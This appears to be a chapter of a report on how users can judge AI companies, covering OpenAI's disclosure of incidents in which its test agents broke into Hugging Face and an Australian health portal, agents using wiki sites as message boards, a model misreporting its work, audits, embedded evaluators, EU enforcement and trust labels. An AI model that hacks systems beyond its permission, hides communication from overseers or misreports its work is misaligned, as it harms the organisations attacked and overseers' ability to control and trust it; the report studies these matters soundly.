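thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. The second conclusion goes too far. The pledge stood for 29 months, and Anthropic announced its removal and explained it. Anthropic also keeps a list of earlier versions, several of them with the changes marked, so outsiders can follow what the company has altered. A company that never promised anything, or that changed its practices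 secretly, would have given them less to go on. GovAI notes as well that frameworks like this one served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can't withdraw a law when circumstances change.

A voluntary promise seems best treated as a company's forecast of its own conduct, which is least reliable when keeping the promise becomes expensive. A user who reads "We will never use your travel history for advertising" should therefore check what happens if the company changes its mind. A contract that gave her 90 days' notice of any change, and the right to have her history deleted before it took effect, would protect her better than the word "never". She could go to court if the company broke the contract, so she would be relying partly on the law.

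### Two incidents at OpenAI

In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into other organisations' systems. These agents lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would behave when booking a flight. They are better evidence of whether OpenAI notices when its systems go wrong and tells the people affected. A user would depend on OpenAI to do both if her passport number leaked.

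The dates below come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Mainly 8–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI gave notice | 21 July, publicly | 10 September, by email to the agency |
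| The public first heard | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the government |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had missed several warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. This is clear evidence of a failure of competence, because OpenAI's monitoring had not shown its staff what their own agents were doing.

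OpenAI took public responsibility a day after it found the evidence. This promptness is only a limited sign of the company's honesty, because OpenAI could hardly count on keeping its part secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and published its own technical account less than two weeks later.

In the Medicare case, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it "found no evidence of patient records being accessed". The government announced the intrusion 97 days after it happened, a delay that falls into three periods with different causes.

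OpenAI apparently didn't know about the intrusion for up to 54 days, which again concerns its competence. It then knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI said it spent this time "validating and investigating the facts". The last 14 days passed after OpenAI had sent its email, though it had used a public mailbox for tips about security flaws instead of contacting the government directly. Staff took a day and a half to notice the message, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without the agency's agreement, which suggests that the organisation that suffers a breach may also prefer silence.

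The 29-day delay is the best evidence of OpenAI's motives, but it is hard to interpret because a careful company might want to confirm the facts first, and a reluctant one would give the same explanation. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted the response "was not good enough" and said the company had learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. In that respect, the late notice to Australia was a more credible signal than the prompt one about Hugging Face, because OpenAI reported something it might have been able to hide.

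However, OpenAI was under pressure by then. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that five days before the email, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. It did so only after Reuters had reported one of the cases, so fear of exposure may have contributed to the notice.

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting such behaviour, along with reports of six incidents. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no deadline for larger investigations, which include cases where it may have to notify outsiders. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen into that group, so the framework might not have made OpenAI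 report it any sooner.

The first batch gives outsiders a baseline for judging the new timetable. OpenAI discovered some of the incidents on 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, and disclosed them 114, 69 and 38 days later. If later reports also include discovery dates, anyone can calculate whether the delay has shrunk. Slow disclosure is common in the industry. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* mentions that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened.

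### Openness and well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a more basic objection to transparency in her 2002 Reith Lectures on BBC radio. She argued that transparency can end secrecy but doesn't prevent deception, which does more damage to trust. People who know that the public will read what they write may become evasive or leave out awkward facts. Readers then have more documents but no better way to tell which are honest. O'Neill thought that people place their trust well when they can question others and check the answers, which readers of a long report usually can't do.

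Her objection applies well to documents aimed at the public. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an assistant's answers without helping them spot errors, and a 200-page system card could reassure people in the same way. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack was 37 pages long, but Forlini points out that it omitted the prompt that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. OpenAI also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, a period that excluded the earlier warning signs.

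The objection is weaker where specialists can compare accounts. Hugging Face's account contained lines of code and evidence from its own systems, so a security researcher could use it to check what OpenAI wrote. Most users will never read either account, but they can benefit if someone they have reason to trust compares the two and reports the result.

Openness can also make a safer company look worse. Suppose one company's agents cause 20 incidents in a year, and it finds and publishes 15 of them. Another company's agents cause 60, but it finds only six and publishes two. A reader who counts published reports would choose the second company, although its agents caused three times as many incidents. OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often its models misbehave.

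A similar difficulty arose at the Australian inquiry. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Anthropic testified that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. This could be because its agents behaved better or because it searched less thoroughly.

If customers punish every admission, companies have a reason to stop looking for problems. Users would do better to ask who discovered a problem, how soon the company told those affected, and whether the same failure happened again. A company that finds its own faults and reports them within days deserves more credit than one that discloses them only after a journalist asks. But these questions help only with incidents that become public, and a company that never looks for incidents has none to report. The Australian government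 is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Such a rule would help candid companies most if it also required every company to search its records and someone checked that they had.

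## What outside auditors, evaluators and regulators can show

Outsiders can confirm that a company has searched its records for incidents only if the company or the law gives them access. People often call any outside check an audit, but some can reveal much more than others.

### Evaluations, audits, certificates and inspections

| Type of check | What the outsider examines | Typical access | Who usually pays |
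|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a model | How the model answers or acts in chosen tests | What customers have, sometimes with unreleased versions | Donors, governments or the developer |
| Audit of a company | Whether its claims are true and its practices meet a standard | Internal records, systems and staff | The company |
| Certification | Whether a product or organisation meets a published standard | Samples, documents and sometimes site visits | The applicant |
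| Legal inspection | Whether the company obeys the law | Whatever the law lets an authority demand | Taxpayers |

Several kinds of outsiders could examine the travel site whose assistant recommended the $780 flight. An evaluator could give the assistant 500 practice bookings and count the mistakes. If the site agreed, an auditor could also read its contracts with airlines and ask who approved the ranking. A legal inspector might be able to demand the contracts. A certifier could confirm that the site stores card numbers as a security standard requires, and would issue the certificate even if the site sold places in its ranking.

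### Why publishing more is not enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its practices with relevant standards. Brundage also led the 2020 work on verifiable claims.

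Publishing more information would not replace an outside audit. Some details, such as exactly how a filter blocks requests for help with weapons, have to stay confidential because criminals could use them. Other details mean little to non-experts. Readers also can't tell whether a company ran its tests under realistic conditions or left out bad results. The company's own staff can see everything, but they may feel pressure to approve a product before its launch date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors with an insider's access and no stake in the result.

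Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI systems or sell assurance, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could gain from growing demand for audits, but the paper also discusses at length how auditing has failed in other industries.

### What an audit would cover

Audits would cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes using a model for cyberattacks or fraud. Unintended behaviour includes an assistant deleting important files or pursuing the wrong goal. Information security covers theft of a model or of users' data. Emergent social phenomena include emotional dependence on an assistant and conversations that encourage self-harm.

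A seriously wrong booking could count as unintended behaviour, and a stolen passport number falls under information security. A hidden commission doesn't fit any of the categories well, because the company intends it and no criminal is involved. The proposal also leaves out companies that only deploy other firms' models, so an auditor could examine a model maker thoroughly and never see the system prompt in which a travel site tells the model to favour sponsors. Brundage and colleagues accept that particular industries will need their own additional checks.

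They compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. A $60 overpayment would presumably also be too small to count, although a million of them would cost users $60 million.

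Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the main product, while the company uses a riskier version internally.
- The company changes the product's instructions, filters or tools after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out in small steps once it has tools.
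- The company protects its public service well but leaves the servers behind it exposed, so a thief could take the model and run it without safeguards.

An audit of a whole AI company would look at its models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who makes decisions and who answers for them. Hardware matters because unexplained use of computing power could reveal a model the company hasn't disclosed.

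### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends years inside a company can support much stronger conclusions than one who spends three weeks with a model. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear to readers.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its normal interface, with the option of switching filters off, plus some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself is true |
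| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Partial view of the model's workings, samples of test logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
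| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

An audit's level describes how much confidence its conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. A favourable AAL-1 report means only that the auditor found no glaring problems in a short audit that relied heavily on the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that customers get the same model the auditor examined. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to expose deliberate fraud.

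Suppose a travel site has 400 contracts with airlines, four of which contain secret commissions, and an auditor's task includes checking payments. At AAL-1, the auditor might just ask the site whether it takes commissions. At AAL-2, she might read 20 contracts chosen at random, which would give her a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four. At AAL-3, she could read all 400. At AAL-4, she would also look for contracts the site had kept out of its files.

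In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They wanted the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon and thought this could be feasible by mid-2026. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible, but they guessed that with prompt investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

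They also estimated costs, with "very high uncertainty". An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost ten cents per user for an assistant with ten million users, but $200 per customer for a travel start-up with 5,000 customers.

### Why findings expire

An auditor's finding applies to a particular version of a system with particular settings, and Brundage and colleagues warn that later changes can make the finding misleading within days or weeks. If a developer updates its assistant every two weeks, and each update has a 5% chance of changing the behaviour that the auditor tested, the chance that the finding still holds after six months and 13 updates is 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

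Some findings last longer than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Software would have to monitor settings that change daily. A certificate would state the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level once they no longer held. But experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

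Most assessments cover a single point in time, and developers sometimes update a model while evaluators are still testing it. An "independently tested" badge on a travel site is therefore weak evidence if it gives neither a date nor the version tested.

Even a current result may not apply outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that evaluators learn much about settings they didn't test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more when testers evaluate a complete system or several agents together instead of a single model. Assistants that book and pay for flights are among these more complicated systems.

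### What evaluators do now

Most outside evaluators have only the access that customers have, but METR has had more. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge what the public version left out. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

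Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have less assurance about METR (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR disclosed this, but readers can't tell whether the approval process changed anything.

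Governments also test models. Brundage and colleagues say that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that it publishes more about its methods and findings than most government evaluators. In tests before release, the institute and its smaller American counterpart found safety problems that developers then addressed.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The agreements that followed differ considerably. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*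 covers an earlier pilot at OpenAI, which the table also includes.

| Evaluators | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher from each, accompanied on site, with internal code, documents and some staff | Only a broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and employee-level access | Anthropic can't block publication but may ask METR to remove narrow categories of information; METR may explain and criticise the removals |
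| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed on 16 November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the September promise. Besides its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. thezvi welcomes the choice of all four but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had rushed a test, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, although Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined.

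Results have come more slowly than agreements. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Apollo had four months of work left in mid-November, so it is unlikely to finish before March 2027. The summer pilot provided independent evidence of several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to CNA.

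Outside evaluators' access also depends on whether employees feel able to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, engineers who hear about the dismissals may tell evaluators less.

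### How much of this testing concerns ordinary users

Evaluators who receive non-public information from developers mainly test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and for deception by models. Apollo's work at OpenAI, for example, will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether monitoring would detect it. These evaluations would not show how often an assistant makes routine errors, such as booking the wrong date.

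Some of this outside scrutiny still helps users. An agent that conceals its actions from its developer could also conceal them from a user, as the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra did when it reported its work inaccurately. Security that protects models from hackers may also protect users' passport numbers. But a clean result on biological weapons doesn't show whether commissions influence an assistant's recommendations.

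Brundage and colleagues found that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not cover emergent social harms such as emotional dependence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers them only in part.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies in six domains and considers current harms. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades may help someone choose between developers but, like a company's total transparency score, they can't show whose assistant finds better flights.

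Outsiders could test much of what ordinary users care about without any special access. For example, they could book trips through an assistant, as a consumer magazine might. Brundage and colleagues note that such tests are easier to scale up. But the testers would need to see contracts or system prompts to find out why an assistant favoured one airline. At present, outsiders who are given access to internal records mostly look for more serious dangers.

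### What the law lets outsiders learn and enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission may also interview a company's staff and has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report violations. The Commission can therefore obtain information that a private auditor sees only with the company's consent.

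The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Their effect depends on how likely the Commission is to catch a violation. Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion could gain €100 million by breaking a rule. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, so the company would lose money on average if its chance of paying that fine were above about 8%. If the Commission usually imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be above about 83%.

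The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for such evaluations.

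In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. The steps reported up to early December were mostly questions and requests, so it is too early to know how the Commission will use its stronger powers. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the security questions. These inquiries may protect Europeans without giving them much information about a particular assistant.

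The EU's AI Office supervises assistants whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, while national authorities generally supervise those built on another firm's model, such as a travel site's assistant. The user in Chicago can't rely on either, but she may benefit if a European order leads a developer to fix a model worldwide.

The EU's voluntary code of practice also encourages private evaluation. Signatories agree to independent outside evaluations, provided they can find qualified assessors. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta has not signed.

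In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that the accord is voluntary. It gives regulators no new power to see documents and users no right to compensation.

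Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, although the companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because a company could keep its promise by hiring a weak auditor and giving it a narrow task.

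The accord may still have some effect. If a company falsely told American customers that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards, the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat the statement as deceptive. A vague promise to work with an auditor would be much harder to enforce.

### Whether auditors can stay independent

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking arrangements it had helped design, for a client it could not easily afford to lose. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress tightened the rules on auditors' independence and created a board to inspect their work.

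Payment by the client does not alone explain the trouble at Enron. Manufacturers also pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) for safety tests, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. Testing labs like UL serve many kinds of manufacturers, so they depend less on any one client, and they test against published standards. Their mark is valuable to manufacturers only while buyers trust it. A toaster also stays the same after it passes. UL's success therefore applies best to narrow claims about AI companies, such as how they store card numbers, and less well to the behaviour of an assistant that changes every month.

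Some current arrangements resemble Enron's more than they should. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do excellent work, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a favourable report reflects its findings or its business relationship with Anthropic.

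METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but much of its work depends on companies giving it access to models and free use of them. A company that disliked a report could give METR less access next time. Funding from donations therefore only partly protects evaluators' independence, and they would be more secure if the law guaranteed their access.

Companies can also shop around for a lenient auditor. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of approving a badly run company. If the company can hire three auditors who judge independently, and publish only a favourable report, its chance of getting at least one approval rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). This would be much harder to do if companies had to announce every audit before it began.

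Auditors could also be paid through industry levies, by funds that regulators run, or by insurers. Insurers have good reason to want accurate results because they pay when things go wrong. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work and don't recommend one. For now, they suggest that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that audit firms avoid depending heavily on one client, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers.

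Embedded evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them, or come to share their assumptions. But evaluators who never visit may miss what matters most. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks. Those inspectors work for a public authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's right to publish without permission partly makes up for this.

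### Checklists and scarce experts

An auditor who follows a fixed checklist can approve a company that has all the required documents and still behaves badly. Inspectors of American financial auditors have repeatedly complained about this. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to choose some of their own tests and to attack systems as a hostile outsider would, as security testers already do. This makes it harder for companies to prepare, but it also makes their results harder to compare, because the tests may differ in difficulty. A sensible audit would combine standard tests with others that the company can't predict.

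There are also too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. The EU's AI Office was adding 38 people in summer 2026 to monitor companies from around the world.

Product testing shows that demand can create qualified labs over time, and software can take over some routine checks. But if governments required thorough audits of every developer immediately, inexperienced firms might rush out poor ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend accrediting auditors and reviewing the quality of their work while the field grows. Because few experts are available, evaluators have good reason to start with the largest developers and the most serious risks, so a small travel site may wait years for its first audit.

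## How a user can combine the evidence

Specialists wrote most of the evidence about assistants and developers for other specialists. Manzini and colleagues note that documentation is often meant for regulators and experts, so someone still has to explain it to the public. The user in Chicago could read a developer's whole system card and get no help deciding whether to pay for the $780 flight.

### Choosing between experts

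A user could rely on the judgment of people who understand the documents, but they sometimes disagree. For example, one reviewer might recommend a travel assistant while another warns against it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts when she can't assess their reasoning, and he describes five kinds of evidence she could use.

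| Evidence | What the user could look for | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether each reviewer answers the other's objections | The better debater may be wrong |
| Agreement of other experts | How many side with each reviewer | They may all have relied on one source |
| Other experts' appraisals | Qualifications and accreditation | Accreditation for AI auditors is still undeveloped |
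| Interests and biases | Who pays each reviewer | An unpaid reviewer can also be biased |
| Track record | Whether earlier verdicts proved right | Most AI auditors have only a short record |

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that she can judge some of them without expertise, and gives the example of an eclipse. Few people can follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a reviewer who warned that an assistant confuses dates gains credibility if its customers later arrive at airports on the wrong day. Track records help least with faults that are hard for users to see, such as secret commissions, because proof that the reviewer was right may take years to emerge.

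For now, the reviewers' interests are probably the easiest of the five for her to check, because she can notice that an evaluator also sells consulting to the company even if she doesn't understand the evaluation.

### How people read signs of trustworthiness

Most people don't compare experts before using an app, and *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) offers a model of how they judge it instead. Users can't directly observe qualities such as an AI system's accuracy, so they rely on trustworthiness cues, meaning any information in the system that can affect their trust. These cues include the answers themselves, explanations and test scores, as well as features unrelated to quality, such as an attractive layout.

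Users process these cues in two ways. In systematic processing, they examine the information carefully. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts approved it, so it must be good". People tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation for systematic processing. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people in which those judging websites mentioned the site's appearance more often than any other cue.

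Liao and Sundar want users to keep their rules of thumb, which no one can give up entirely, and want developers to make those rules work better by displaying only warranted cues. They call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects a quality that matters, and users who see it adjust their trust to match that quality.

A badge for secure card storage on a travel site could meet the first two conditions and fail the third. The site stores card numbers safely, and this matters, but a customer may take the badge to mean that the site finds good flights. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study with a similar result. Online shoppers who saw a seal certifying a shop's business practices and security expected better products.

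### What certification labels do

A certification label should let users benefit from an audit without reading it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested one with 302 people in Switzerland. Participants rated their trust in two imaginary uses of AI, one with high stakes, such as medical diagnosis, and one with low stakes, such as price comparison. They then learned about a real Swiss label with 35 criteria and rated the same uses again with the label attached. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 for high stakes and from 67 to 73 for low stakes.

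Because the same people gave both ratings, they could easily guess what the researchers expected, which may have increased the effect. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing the label to only some participants. In the largest of its three experiments, with 846 people in the UK, a label raised trust in a fictional AI system's ability by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and trust in its goodwill and integrity by about 1 point. But the comparison group read that their system had "not received a certification label", a notice that few real products carry. Some of the difference may therefore come from suspicion of the unlabelled system.

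Tausch and colleagues found no such effect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to give to an investment adviser. For one group, the adviser was a program with no stated quality checks. A second group got the same program with a certificate from TÜV, an organisation Germans know for its car inspections, and a third got it with a mathematical proof that it respected clients' risk preferences. A fourth group got a human adviser.

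| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| Program, no stated checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Program with TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Program with mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human adviser | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three programs were small enough to be due to chance. A proof of this kind is stronger than any test in one respect, because it covers every possible input, not just the cases testers tried. Participants had no way to appreciate that. But those who read about the proof felt they understood the program better than those who got no information, although the notice taught them little about how the program worked.

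One reason for the null result may be the unusually candid descriptions. Participants with the certified program also read that certification did not ensure that it worked correctly. Another may be that labels mainly help products with middling reputations. *Bridging the Communication Gap*, a 2025 preprint that reviews this idea and the conflicting studies, concludes that labels do not always increase trust. In the published version, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) report that their interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves or leave certification to outsiders.

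The word "trustworthy" can affect how people see an AI even without a certificate. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that used either "trustworthy" or "reliable". "Trustworthy" made the AI seem more benevolent, but it did not significantly change how people judged specific driving scenarios.

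All these systems were imaginary, so the experiments can show whether a label increases trust but not whether it helps people trust the right systems. To find out, researchers would have to put labels on both good and bad assistants, let people use them, and see whether people relied more on the good ones. An honest certifier's label should help people do that, but a label that any company can give itself would raise trust in good and bad assistants alike.

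Labels can also leave out what users most want to know. Only 55% of the people in Scharowski and colleagues' survey agreed that the Swiss label addressed their concerns about AI. In interviews with 12 other people, some wanted a measure of accuracy and feared that a label without one could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 understood "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, as its designers meant it. The heading covers equal treatment of users, so an assistant that steered all its users to the same sponsor might well meet that requirement.

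### What a signal is worth

The user in Chicago can work out how much a label or an audit should change her mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a travel site's developer is trustworthy, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The earlier formula, a form of Bayes' rule, multiplies her odds by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of trustworthy companies that give the signal and *b* is the share of untrustworthy ones that do. With the rates below, an independent audit raises her odds to 4.5 to 1, or a chance of 82%. The 60% and the values of *a* and *b* are invented because nobody has measured them.

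| Signal | *a* | *b* | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a claim about itself | 95% | 85% | 63% |
| The company passes an independent audit | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| It passes an audit, with a 25% chance that the auditor is captured | 90% | 45% | 75% |
| It passes an audit by a captured auditor | 90% | 90% | 60% |

The audit is much stronger evidence than the company's own claim, but only because untrustworthy companies usually fail it. In this example, a captured auditor, one that serves the companies it checks, passes trustworthy and untrustworthy companies equally often, so its approval should not change her estimate of whether the company is trustworthy. The third row shows that even suspecting capture removes a good part of the audit's value as evidence.

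A failed audit would change her estimate more than a pass would. If the auditor is independent, a failure would lower her estimate from 60% to 18%, since only one in ten trustworthy companies fails. But she will seldom hear of a failure if companies can keep the results private.

A second independent audit with the same pass rates would raise her estimate from 82% to 93%. If the second auditor only repeated the first one's findings, the estimate would stay at 82%. Goldman similarly argues that a hundred people who repeat one expert's opinion add no evidence for it. A user who finds five favourable reviews of an assistant should therefore check whether all five quote the company's own test.

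Her starting point matters too. Someone who begins at 20% and accepts the same pass rates reaches only 43% after the independent audit, so two sensible people can read the same report and still disagree about the company.

The same reasoning applies to products without a label. de Almeida and colleagues report that people trusted an unlabelled system less after they had seen a labelled one. This loss of trust makes sense only if nearly all good companies have the label.

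### Checking the choice instead of the company

Even a good estimate of the developer's character leaves the user with a decision about one flight. In the flight experiments, the midpoints of the two fare ranges were $750 apart, and the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. A customer who always accepted their advice would therefore lose an average of

0.469 × $750 ≈ $352.

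The request for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable flight, which cut the rate to 1.0%, would reduce the average loss to $7.50.

We can compare this request with an audit. Suppose again that she gives the site a 60% chance of being trustworthy, and that a trustworthy site would not favour sponsors at all.

| What she does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | 0.40 × $352 ≈ $141 |
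| Accepts it after the site passes an independent audit | 0.18 × $352 ≈ $64 |
| Asks for the table, with no audit | 0.40 × $7.50 = $3 |

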